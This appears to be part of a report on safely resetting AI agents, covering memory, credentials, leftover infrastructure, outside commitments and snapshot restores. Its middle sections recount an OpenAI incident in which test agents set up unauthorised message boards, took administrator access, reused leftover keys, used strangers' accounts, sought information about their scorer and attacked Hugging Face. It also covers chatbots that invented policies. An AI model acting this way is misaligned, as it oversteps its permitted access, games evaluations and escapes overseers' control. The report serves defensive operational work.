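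### Why clearing the agent's memory isn't enough

The earlier invoice server example showed why clearing a conversation doesn't change a provider's records. METR found a less familiar case, in which part of an agent's own memory returned to an earlier state but its messages elsewhere did not.

The containers that held OpenAI's test agents sometimes reset unexpectedly. A reset removed recent activity from an agent's transcript, returning its memory to an earlier point. Messages the agent had posted on the shared package server remained, including any it no longer remembered writing. The agents seem to have noticed, because some began backing up their notes on the server.

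Besides clearing an agent's memory, an operator could rebuild the sandbox or close the whole cloud account, which would also remove the infrastructure inside. This works if everything the agent created is in a place the operator can destroy, which is a good reason to give each run its own cloud account.

Rebuilding a developer's own servers doesn't remove anything the agent created elsewhere. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents in a training run that May used other people's accounts to create a repository and small web applications on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, agents stored files in a stranger's account at another company.

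### How old work reaches a new instance

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to track the prices of 900 competing shops. The agent rents a server, stores the prices in a database and sets up an alert that opens a support ticket whenever some prices are missing. A month later, the retailer drops the project and resets the agent by clearing its conversation and notes. The retailer then asks a new instance to work through the open support tickets.

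That night, the collection program fails. In the morning, the new instance finds a ticket that reads "Price collection incomplete: 488 shops missing". It follows a link to the database, sees that only 412 shops have prices, and repairs the program, though nobody asked it to track prices. The ticket made an old aim look like a current fault, and the half-filled database showed what the finished job would be.

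In a documented case from OpenAI, agents in a new evaluation run on July 19 found key material and code that earlier runs had left in storage on the package server. They used these to regain administrator access. OpenAI says the new run's agents were running on a different internal model from the one responsible for most of the earlier activity.

This case also shows a weakness in the argument, because a leftover key helps whoever finds it, whatever their aim. The July 19 agents were working on their own evaluation, and using the key doesn't show that they had adopted anyone else's aim. Half-built work is stronger evidence of an inherited aim because it suggests a particular way to finish. A key is usually more neutral, although it may revive a plan that a new run would otherwise have found too difficult.

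Much leftover infrastructure will also go unnoticed. A server in a forgotten region of a cloud account is probably even harder for a new instance to come across than the leftover files in the experiments by Das and colleagues. Alerts are more likely to be noticed because they are designed to get attention.

### When a new instance treats old work as its job

Operators often give agents broad instructions, such as "keep our systems working". The agent has to infer which systems matter and what "working" means from what it finds. A failed job or an unfinished table looks like something somebody wanted done, but there is rarely a record of who asked for it or whether they still want it.

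The agents on OpenAI's package server sent each other requests and assignments, which METR says they may have taken as instructions. One agent became a central coordinator. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. When a large project on the board turned into an attack on Hugging Face, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active there joined quickly.

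Most of them also had reasons of their own. METR classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
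| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent was trying to pass its own test, so nearly all of them would have had a use for information about the scorer even without a request from the others. The numbers are also rough, because METR's investigators relied on AI agents for this analysis and didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

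Better evidence that agents adopted other agents' aims comes from cases where they volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tests. Some agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to break into so that others could learn what happened next. One reasoned that it "should obey collective". An agent pursuing only its assigned task would normally have refused. However, many volunteers had little budget left or thought their results were already spoiled, so they may have seen little risk in volunteering.

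Other models might be less willing to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and a researcher who spoke to METR suggested this might explain the cooperation. METR also found that one of these agents judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part.

Another objection is that the operator may want the old work to continue. People often set up servers to keep running unattended, so a new instance that finds and repairs a broken service may be doing what the operator hoped.

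After shutting the agent down, the operator in the DN42 case asked the network's maintainers to accept the pull request so that it could restart "smaller", according to *Runaway AI agent on DN42 & Etiquette for sharing AI output*. The operator still wanted to scan the network but no longer wanted five large servers. A new instance that found those servers still running, with no note about the bill, could easily have concluded that five was the right number.

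A server that the operator has reviewed and kept belongs to the retained set. The argument applies only to infrastructure that remains because nobody decided whether to keep it. The operator need not delete everything it hasn't reviewed, since deleting a server that customers depend on could do more harm than leaving it running.

### Why lasting infrastructure makes carry-over more likely

For one new instance, the probability of carry-over through found work is

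p = f × a × c

Here f is the probability that the instance finds the old work, a is the probability that it treats that work as its job if it finds it, and c is the probability that it can then act on it. If these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then p is 0.06.

But a server can outlast many instances. If n instances have the same chance and respond independently, the probability that at least one continues the old work is

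1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 instances, this is about 71 percent. The three starting values are invented, and the true figure would be lower if the instances respond alike, as instances of the same model often do. Still, one new instance ignoring an old server doesn't show that the next 20 will all ignore it too.

### The message boards on OpenAI's package server

The argument can be tested against the events at OpenAI between May and July 2026, because OpenAI replaced the package server partway through. Its report gives the following sequence:

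- **May 12–13.** An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, agents began to discover notes of this kind and add their own, and the notes became a message board.
- **June 26–27.** Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the server and created accounts on it. An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
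- **July 4–6.** Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable. OpenAI took the deployment offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then brought a rebuilt server online with tighter restrictions.
- **July 7.** Cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
- **July 8.** Agents began a new message board on the rebuilt server, using a different method to leave notes.
- **July 11–13.** Agents that shared information through the new board broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

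The agents returned to the same kind of server and did the same kind of thing, but surviving infrastructure can explain the new board only if something from the old server reached them. OpenAI told METR that the replacement was freshly initialised and that the switch erased all the old messages. METR didn't confirm this independently, and it saw only one transcript from before the switch. If OpenAI is right, the agents of July 8 couldn't have read the notes from May and June.

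METR's account of how the main board began also suggests that the idea didn't come from leftover notes. The agent that started it found that it could create entries on the server while looking for information about its task. Seven hours later, it had concluded that the task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same server, so it used an entry to ask them for help. It didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Since two boards started separately on the same day, these agents seem to have come up with the idea easily.

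The infrastructure outside OpenAI could in principle have carried something over. Replacing the package server did not affect the web applications from May, which were on Hugging Face. But OpenAI found no evidence connecting those applications to the July attack.

OpenAI shared one package server among many agents both before and after the rebuild. This made a board possible both times, but the sharing was the operator's choice rather than something an earlier run left behind.

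### Training as a rival explanation

While agents were using the old board, OpenAI trained the agents that later began the July 8 board. Replacing a server doesn't change what a model has learned, so the weights could have carried the behaviour into July.

OpenAI's later review of training records supports this explanation. In rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels even when the official collaboration tool was switched off. Some first wrote notes to shared systems as memory or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to collaborate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message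 board a more obvious idea during the evaluations.

The review doesn't establish that the model learned the habit from the May board. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, which rewards agents for working together. A model with that training might have started a board in July even without one in May.

The agents' circumstances could also have produced the board again, which would be recurrence. The agent that left the first request in May had a task it couldn't complete with the tools available, and so did many of the agents in July. OpenAI used 898 ExploitGym tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The May board also shows that agents could start a board without an earlier one to learn from.

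OpenAI could help separate these explanations with control runs that give the same tasks and a new, empty server to a version of the model saved before May. If that version rarely started boards, training since then would be the likelier cause, although the runs wouldn't show which part of the training was responsible.

OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison, and METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Training and recurrence therefore both remain plausible explanations for the events of July 8. Both may have contributed, and either fits the evidence better than surviving infrastructure does.

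### What passed between runs after July 8

The evidence for infrastructure is much stronger after the new board appeared. OpenAI launched further groups of agents on July 10 and 11, and many found the board already full of information. On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. Agents in later evaluations could read the credentials on the server, so they didn't need to have learned them in training.

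The agent that had started the main board also decided that a newer agent, with far more of its budget left, could take over its research. It posted an encoded file of findings, and the newer agent read the file and skipped an inspection that the first had already done. OpenAI had given both agents the same task, so the file passed on progress rather than a new aim. The first agent was also still running, so this was more like a handover between two running agents than an inheritance after a reset.

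Activity on the board fell after many agents stopped on July 12, but the messages remained. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the earlier agents' convention for signing messages. METR didn't investigate this further because it fell outside the agreed dates. The clearest example of this carryover is the key material that agents found on July 19. Training can teach a model to look for leftover keys, but these agents recovered this particular key material from storage.

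The runs mostly passed on means and information, such as credentials, code, research notes and ways of organising work. Each agent still had its own assigned task, and most joined the shared projects because they expected some benefit for that task. The main exception is the agents that gave up their own chances for the group. The incident therefore supports the claim that infrastructure can expose new instances to old work, but it gives weaker support to the claim that those instances then adopt the old aims.

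OpenAI's two cleanups also covered different things. The first, on July 5 and 6, dealt with a compromised server. The leaders of the incident response didn't yet understand what the agents' messages meant, and the trained model remained in use. Revoking credentials didn't prevent a new board either, because agents could post to it with the minimal access they needed to install software.

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. OpenAI then rebuilt the compromised systems and removed the package server from that research environment. It also began a process to preserve and remove the files in the stranger's account. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

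## Commitments made to outside parties

Commitments are the layer that no operator can delete alone. A commitment is anything an outside party is entitled or likely to rely on because of what the agent said or did, whether or not the agent still has a record of the exchange. An order to a print shop that the agent drafts but never sends is not a commitment, but once the agent sends it, the shop may still be filling the order after a reset has erased every trace of it from the agent's system.

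### Legal obligations and expectations

Some commitments are legal obligations that the other party can enforce, such as an order, a contract or a payment that is due. Others are only expectations, which the other party has no right to enforce but will probably act on.

| What the agent did | Kind of commitment | What the other party may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered 400 brochures | Legal obligation | Print them and demand payment |
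| Accepted a customer's payment | Legal obligation | Demand the goods or a refund |
| Promised a journalist a reply by Thursday | Expectation | Hold the article until Thursday |
| Arranged to meet a job applicant | Expectation | Take a day off work and travel |
| Published a software package | Usually an expectation | Build products that break if the package disappears |

Expectations can spread to people who never dealt with the agent. In April 2025, a support bot for the code editor Cursor told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. The bot had invented this policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), and the claim circulated on Hacker News and Reddit before a Cursor co-founder corrected it. People who believed the claim would still have believed it if the bot's conversation had been deleted.

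An agent can also create work for its operator just by receiving a message. A customer who disputes a charge in a chat window may have started a process with a legal deadline. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a company can miss such a deadline if its chatbot doesn't pass the message on. Deleting the conversation before anybody reads it could also cause the company to miss the deadline.

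### What the operator loses with the record

Suppose an agent orders 400 brochures on Monday at €2 each, for delivery on the 20th, and declines a €150 rush fee. On Wednesday, the operator clears the conversation, which held the only copy of the order number and the terms. On the 20th, the printer sends an invoice for €950, which is €150 more than the agreed price.

The operator can't tell whether the agent ordered the brochures or agreed to the fee, so it may refuse a valid €800 bill or pay €150 it doesn't owe. The printer still has the whole exchange, so the operator depends on the printer's version, which could be mistaken or self-serving.

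As with the invoice emails, the operator can't trace the order back to the original request. Deletion could break the law in some cases because, as Mondaq notes, a chatbot conversation can fall under an existing duty to preserve records.

### Who answers for an agent's promises

US law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

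State law is more explicit. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under West Virginia's *Automated transaction* statute, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An operator could therefore owe money for the brochure order without ever having seen it.

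These statutes rule out one excuse but leave other questions open. The vendor newsletter TinyFish points out that E-SIGN doesn't define when a machine's action is attributable to someone. Maine's version of the uniform act leaves a contract's terms to the law that normally governs it.

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, offers one way to decide whether an agent's commitment counts as its operator's. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business allowed its chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. If an operator puts an agent in charge of its official order channel, a customer may be able to hold the operator to an order the agent was instructed to refuse.

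A customer can also have a claim without any contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, so the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

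The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. An operator can therefore owe money for an agent's statement even if it never became part of a contract.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight, reasoning that the airline would have produced a different figure if it had one. An operator that has erased its agent's records could similarly lack evidence to dispute an outside party's claim.

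In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable after its chatbot falsely described the practice's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The law firm CMS (2026) reports that a consumer association brought the case to stop the false statements, and that the decision was still open to appeal in June.

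China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, holding that a language-model app's promise to pay a user did not bind the developer. The user had asked about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the app then promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. City News Service quotes the court as saying that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent".

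The facts differed from those in Moffatt's case. The Hangzhou user was asking a general-purpose app about somebody else's university, and the developer had warned users about errors. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares. An agent that orders goods or answers customers for its operator is closer to Air Canada's chatbot. But the Hangzhou court's reasoning about intent is broad, and it's hard to predict how a Chinese court would treat an order placed by a working agent.

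In the most important recent US decision on agents, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order on August 4, 2026 that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. This depended on how the agent worked. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers only sent the browser instructions. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. The decision concerns access to computers, not contracts, but if courts reasoned the same way about purchases, the user who gave the agent its task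 would owe the payment.

These disputes depended on questions such as who deployed the system, what it told the other party and whether that party reasonably relied on it. A later reset doesn't change the answers to those questions, although none of the disputes involved an agent that had been reset.

### When the other party writes back

Suppose the printer emails on Friday: "As agreed, the proof is attached. Please approve it by five so we can start printing." The operator reset the agent on Wednesday, and the new instance now answers the company's email. It has no record of any brochures, but the message looks like part of today's work. If the printer's reply quotes the earlier emails, it also puts the old agent's words back into the context.

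If the new instance approves the proof, the old run's project continues without anyone having decided that it should. If it tells the printer there must be some mistake, the operator may be breaking a contract. The instance also can't tell from the email alone whether the terms are right or whether there was ever a deal, since a fraudster could send the same message.

This is carry-over, and the operator can't prevent it by deleting more, because the text is in the printer's mailbox. Blocking the printer's emails would keep the old deal out of the context but leave the printer without an answer. A short record of the order in the retained set is a better solution, because whoever reads the printer's emails can check them against it.

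Human staff have been in a similar position. KSL TV's *What is a company's obligation to customers* (2024) describes a Utah man, Robert Brown, whose home warranty company agreed in an online chat to pay him $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. He was told several times in the chat that the payment was on its way. When it didn't arrive, he phoned, and an employee explained that he had been talking to an AI system that had been confusing customers for about a week. The company refused to pay.

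Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports a similar case at BMW Toronto. The dealer's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, and a sales representative then phoned to withdraw the offer and said the real figure was $20,000. The dealer honoured the first offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it. Neither company had reset its chatbot, but both cases show that a deal can surprise the people responsible for it.

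### Compensating is different from undoing

An operator that doesn't want to go through with a commitment usually can't undo it completely. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases. Long transactions can hold up other users, so the paper proposes splitting each one into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or it runs compensating transactions "to amend a partial execution".

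DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* explains that each step Tᵢ has its own compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga gets as far as step j and can't continue, the whole sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

with the compensations in reverse order. If s is the state of the world before a step, undoing the step would mean

Cᵢ(Tᵢ(s)) = s

Compensation only has to lead to a state that is acceptable in place of s. Other users can see the result of each step as soon as it is complete, so they may act on it before the compensation runs.

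Suppose an agent is organising a two-day workshop. It books a hotel for €900, then train tickets for €400, but then finds no meeting room free. It cancels the train tickets and gets back €360, then cancels the hotel, which keeps a 15 percent fee and returns €765. Both bookings are gone, but the operator has lost €175. The hotel may have turned away another guest, and colleagues who saw the dates may have moved their appointments.

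A reset halfway through would make this worse. Whoever cancels the hotel needs the booking reference, access to the account and the cancellation deadline. If the operator clears the agent on Thursday, the hotel stops accepting cancellations on Friday and nobody finds the booking until Monday, the loss could rise from €135 to €900.

An operator also has less control than the saga model requires. A database system can run its own compensating transactions, but an operator may need the other party's agreement, and a hotel can refuse a refund. Some acts, such as emailing confidential figures to the wrong person, have no adequate compensation. The operator can ask the recipient to delete the figures but can't make the recipient forget them.

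### Restoring a snapshot rewinds only the agent

Restoring a snapshot from before the agent made a commitment does not undo the payment, email or order. It can be worse than clearing the conversation. An agent with an empty context has no information about the payment, but an agent restored to the moment before it still has the task of paying and no record of having paid, so it may pay again.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent repeats an irreversible action after being restored to an earlier snapshot. They connected Claude Code, using the open model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. They saved the snapshot after the agent had checked the details but before it acted. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials in which they restored the snapshot, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

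The bank checked for duplicates by comparing the reference number on each transfer with those it had already processed. This works when a program retries by sending exactly the same request. The restored agent wrote the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a new transfer. Zheng and colleagues note that setting a model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent such differences, because of small rounding effects in the hardware.

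The same researchers found that a restore could make a used approval usable again. An agent used a single-use approval and was then restored to the moment before it did so, which put the approval back in its context. When the approval service checked only whether the approval was genuine, the agent reused it for a different action in 2 of 2 attempts. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Restoring the agent doesn't change the service's records, and revoking a credential at the service that accepts it works for the same reason.

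These are small tests with one model, one agent program and simulated services, and the researchers placed the snapshots where they expected trouble. They show how the failure happens but not how common it is. A more capable model might check the bank's records before paying, though it would need a reason to suspect that it had already paid. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. Outside the laboratory, users had reported emails sent twice in one of these frameworks and repeated charges in another.

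In a larger study of restores, *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run, and looked for five kinds of failure. In the kind most relevant to commitments, an outside effect remains after the restore, but the restored agent has no record of it. The agent may then repeat the action and may leave the first result unmanaged. For example, it may request a second access key with no record that the first is still active.

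The study found this failure in 40 of 1,735 runs, or 2.3 percent. A manual check suggested that the detection method missed about a tenth of cases, so the true number is probably around 44. The rate is low mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. It would probably be much higher for an agent that mostly pays invoices and emails suppliers.

Saving more of the agent's state doesn't solve the problem. One of the five systems, E2B, saves a sandbox's files and running programs together, and its restores never left the internal state incomplete or inconsistent. But in 55 of its runs, the restored agent depended on something outside the sandbox that had changed since the snapshot. For example, an agent restored with last month's list of recipients could send documents to someone who has since left the company.

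Developers might hope to avoid the problem by choosing carefully when to save the agent's progress. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to resources. They caused a failure between the action and the save, then restored the agent:

- If the agent acted first and saved afterwards, the restored agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 tasks.
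- If it saved first and acted afterwards, the restored agent had a record of an action that never took place, so it could skip a payment that was still due. Recovery failed in 93 of the 96.

Every task in this test failed at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't predict how often an ordinary restore goes wrong, but they do show that neither order is safe. Wu and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the snapshot, such as a lasting record of completed actions or a service that recognises repeated requests. The bank in the *ACRFence* test could recognise repeats but received a new reference number each time. Ordinary software should therefore create the reference number before the first attempt and store it where a restore can't erase it.

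Zheng and colleagues propose a tool that would log irreversible actions and check the log after a restore. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the tool would return the original result instead of paying again. If the agent tried something different, the tool would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course. They haven't built the tool yet, and it would rely on a second language model, which could make mistakes, to determine whether two requests mean the same thing.

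### What it means to clear a commitment

The operator can't delete a commitment, so clearing this layer means making sure no outside party is still relying on something that no one will do.

The simplest way to settle an agent's commitment is to fulfill it, for example by paying a printer or sending a journalist a reply. Otherwise, the operator can cancel it under its terms or with the other party's agreement, and compensate them for any loss. Either way, the operator should keep the receipt or written cancellation, because a supplier may ask about the order long after the reset.

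If the operator can't finish or cancel a commitment immediately, a named person needs to take it over. That person should read the terms, accept responsibility for them and tell the other party whom to contact. A new instance can do much of the work, but it shouldn't hold the only record of the commitment, because the next reset could erase that record.

The reset should keep the handover record. The record should contain the other party's name, what the agent promised, the due date, the reference number, any money already paid, the cancellation terms and who authorised the deal. It should also use exact dates, because a note that reads "delivery tomorrow" is misleading by the end of the week. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most commonly "now".

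Sometimes the operator will think a promise doesn't bind it, as the developer in Hangzhou did. A person should decide whether it does and tell the other party quickly. Robert Brown might have looked for another way to pay for his air conditioner if the warranty company had corrected the chatbot's first assurance.

The operator can search sent emails, calendars, order confirmations, bank charges and the sites where the agent could publish software for commitments, but it will probably miss some. If the agent made a promise in a supplier's chat window, the supplier may have the only record. Somebody should therefore keep reading messages sent to the old agent's addresses and have the authority to deal with them. This work can continue long after the rest of the reset is finished. If the agent promised a customer free repairs for two years, somebody must be responsible for that promise for the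 full two years.

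## Which layers a reset has to clear, and in what order

During a reset, the operator can review some of what the earlier run made and keep what is good, but it has to delete other things because no review could show that they are safe. It also has to settle the earlier run's commitments with whoever is relying on them.

### What to do with each layer

| Layer | What the operator should do | Reason |
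|---|---|---|
| Context | Empty it | It is usually too long to review, and anything worth keeping fits in a short record |
| Stored memory | Empty it, then put back the records that pass review | A person can read the notes, but one overlooked line can carry an old aim |
| Credentials | Revoke the old ones and issue new ones | Looking at a key doesn't show who else has a copy |
| Running processes | Stop them, along with triggers and sub-agents; a script may stay after review | A person can read a script in full, but can't tell from a sub-agent's context what it will do next |
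| Provisioned infrastructure | Review each item, then keep it or remove it | Customers or colleagues may depend on it |
| Commitments | Fulfil them, cancel them or hand them to a named person | The other party still relies on them after the reset |

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes a protocol for software projects that treats credentials in this way. When a session pauses, the protocol saves the current task, past decisions and a summary of the agent's memory, but not the tokens that authorised its actions. Circumstances may have changed during the pause, so validators must re-evaluate the work before issuing new tokens. This approach seems unusual, since Ding and colleagues found that research mostly treats credentials as configuration.

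Removing text from the prompt may not be enough to empty the context, because some model servers keep a session's intermediate results, called its KV cache, from one turn to the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests on seven families of open models in which an agent abandoned a line of work. The next request no longer contained the abandoned text, but the cache remained and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them. Starting a completely new session should avoid this problem, but deleting the last few turns of an old one may not.

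### How deep a reset has to go

An operator who resets an agent because its context has grown too long usually needs to clear only the context. The notes, keys and servers should stay, because the same people want the same work to continue. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for recovering from errors, restores an agent's context and environment together but keeps information from failed attempts for the agent to use when it tries again. The main precaution is to check for open orders and background jobs before clearing the context, which may contain the only record of them.

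A reset between two customers has to keep the second customer's run from seeing or using anything that belongs to the first. The operator has to empty the context but can often separate the other layers instead of deleting them. In AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation*, the agent gets credentials limited to the customer whose request it is handling. AWS also recommends dividing an agent's memory by user and session. The first customer's servers and scheduled jobs can keep working, as long as the second customer's run can't reach them.

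Separate files may not be enough for a complete reset. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which describes reusable desktop environments for training agents, warns that an open document or file handle must not carry old content into the next session. Otherwise, the next agent could see the previous agent's document on its screen even though the file on disk is clean.

When the operator doubts an agent's aims, the reset has to cover all six layers. The old agent shouldn't clean up after itself or choose which notes to keep, and somebody should check its list of leftovers against records it couldn't edit. The operator should also be stricter about memory. A supplier's address can be checked with the supplier, but a note such as "always order early" is advice from the agent whose judgement is in question. If a developer has trained the model on the run's records, the operator also needs a version from before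 that training.

### A purchasing agent with 27 leftovers

The following example is constructed. A hotel group uses an agent to buy supplies. In spring, the operator told it to build up a reserve of coffee. The operator later dropped the plan, but in October the agent is still buying coffee. The agent runs on a rented server, and a reset has to deal with 27 items:

- the context, which holds two days of messages and tool outputs
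- 14 memory records: ten facts about suppliers, two instructions about the coffee reserve, and two records with the terms of open orders
- 3 credentials: a cloud key, a login for a wholesale marketplace, and a token for the purchasing mailbox
- 2 scheduled jobs: one starts an agent every Monday at 7:00 with the message "Bring the coffee reserve up to 400 kg", and the other copies the memory records to a backup folder each night
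- 5 cloud resources: the server, its disk, a fixed network address, a price database, and a storage area for invoices
- 2 open orders: 200 kg of coffee and 60 tablecloths

The table shows what remains if the operator stops at each stage.

| Layer | Context only | Memory too | Credentials and jobs too | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Memory records | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 supplier facts, kept after review |
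| Credentials | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled jobs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud resources | 5 | 5 | 5 | Price database and invoices, kept after review |
| Open orders | 2 | 2 | 2 | Coffee cancelled; tablecloths assigned to a buyer |
| **Items without a decision** | **26** | **12** | **7** | **0** |

If the operator clears only the context, the next instance reads the two coffee instructions in memory and keeps buying. If the operator clears the memory too, nothing happens until Monday at 7:00, when the scheduled job starts an agent with the coffee message. The marketplace login still works, so that agent can place another order.

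Revoking the credentials and deleting the jobs prevents this. But the server still costs money, and 200 kg of coffee is still on its way. The operator has also deleted the record of the order's terms, so it may not know the deadline for cancelling.

The table lists the layers from easiest to hardest to clear. That is a bad order to follow, though many people probably would.

### How one missed item brings back others

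Suppose the agent wrote a startup script after a server crash. Whenever the server boots, the script refills the agent's memory from the backup folder if it is empty. It also recreates any missing scheduled jobs.

The operator clears the context, memory, credentials and jobs but leaves the server for later. On Sunday night, the provider restarts the server for maintenance. By Monday morning, all 14 records and both jobs are back, and at 7:00 a new instance receives the coffee message. The old marketplace login no longer works, so it can't order coffee unless the operator has saved a new login somewhere the instance can find it.

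*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting a record from an agent's stored memory did not reduce leaks of the record's content, because the content was still in the running session. That session could presumably write the deleted record back to memory.

Saved sessions can also bring back work, including scheduled tasks. The agent examined in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reloaded a saved transcript without checking whether anyone had altered it. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), ending the main session of a Claude Code agent team ends the other agents' processes, but the team's task list stays on disk, and a resumed session picks it up. In releases before 2.1.178, entries for agents that no longer existed also stayed, and later runs had to deal with them.

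A reset can also miss another agent. In an exchange reproduced in *Mind Viruses* (2026), an agent called Aero started with an empty memory and received a message from an agent called Zephyr about clearing out the workspace. Aero searched the computer and listed a user's credentials, budget and research notes as clutter. It saved a checklist of items to remove to its own memory, then asked Zephyr for the full "Workspace Reset Protocol" before deleting anything. Aero's empty memory did not protect it, because Zephyr was still running and could supply a new plan.

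### An order for clearing

A reset is safer if the operator deals with an item before anything that item can restore. The operator should also keep any item it needs for finding or removing something else until that work is done.

1. Pause the agent and record what exists. This comes first because later steps destroy the information. The operator should search the cloud account, the scheduler, the mailbox and the marketplace as well as the agent's notes. In IT Brew's article on decommissioning agents, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity and mapping who depends on the agent.
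2. Stop triggers and supervisors, since they can restart whatever the operator stops later. In the example, these are the two scheduled jobs and the startup script.
3. Revoke access. Finding every process takes time, and revocation limits what the undiscovered ones can do meanwhile, once any tokens that the service can't cancel have expired.
4. Stop the remaining processes and sub-agents.
5. Remove infrastructure or keep it after review. By now, no program from the old run should be able to create more of it or change what the operator is reviewing.
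6. Settle commitments. No leftover agent can now place another order while the operator is cancelling the first. The operator doesn't have to wait for every delivery, because a named person can take over the orders that remain open.
7. Clear the memory and context. They may contain clues to a forgotten server or order, so they go late. They can't do much harm in the meantime, because the agent is paused and nothing is loading them.
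8. Check the result before the next run begins.

*CUA-Sandbox* uses a similar order on a smaller scale. It cuts off the old session's input, lets pending saves and background work finish, and prepares clean files and a clean profile. It sends input to the new session only after that session passes its checks.

As a final check, the operator should list what still exists instead of relying on a success message. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg, a customer of the cloud provider Railway, reports that two deletion requests returned success but left a storage volume in place. The volume appeared in the command-line list and through the API, but not on the project's main screen or in its settings. This is one customer's complaint, which Railway hasn't confirmed, but checking by a different route from the one used for deletion takes little effort.

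### Where the steps conflict

The operator may need a credential to delete a server. If the hotel group revokes its only cloud key in step 3, it can't remove anything in step 5. It should clean up with an administrator login that the old run never had. If there isn't one, it can create a temporary credential and revoke it after the cleanup.

The two order records cause a similar problem, because the memory holding them also contains the coffee instructions. In step 1, the operator should copy the order numbers, terms and deadlines to a separate list and check them against the marketplace. The operator can then clear the whole memory without losing track of the orders.

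Some infrastructure also has to stay in place after step 5. The hotel group may need the stored invoices to dispute a bill for the coffee, so it should keep the storage area at least until it has settled that order.
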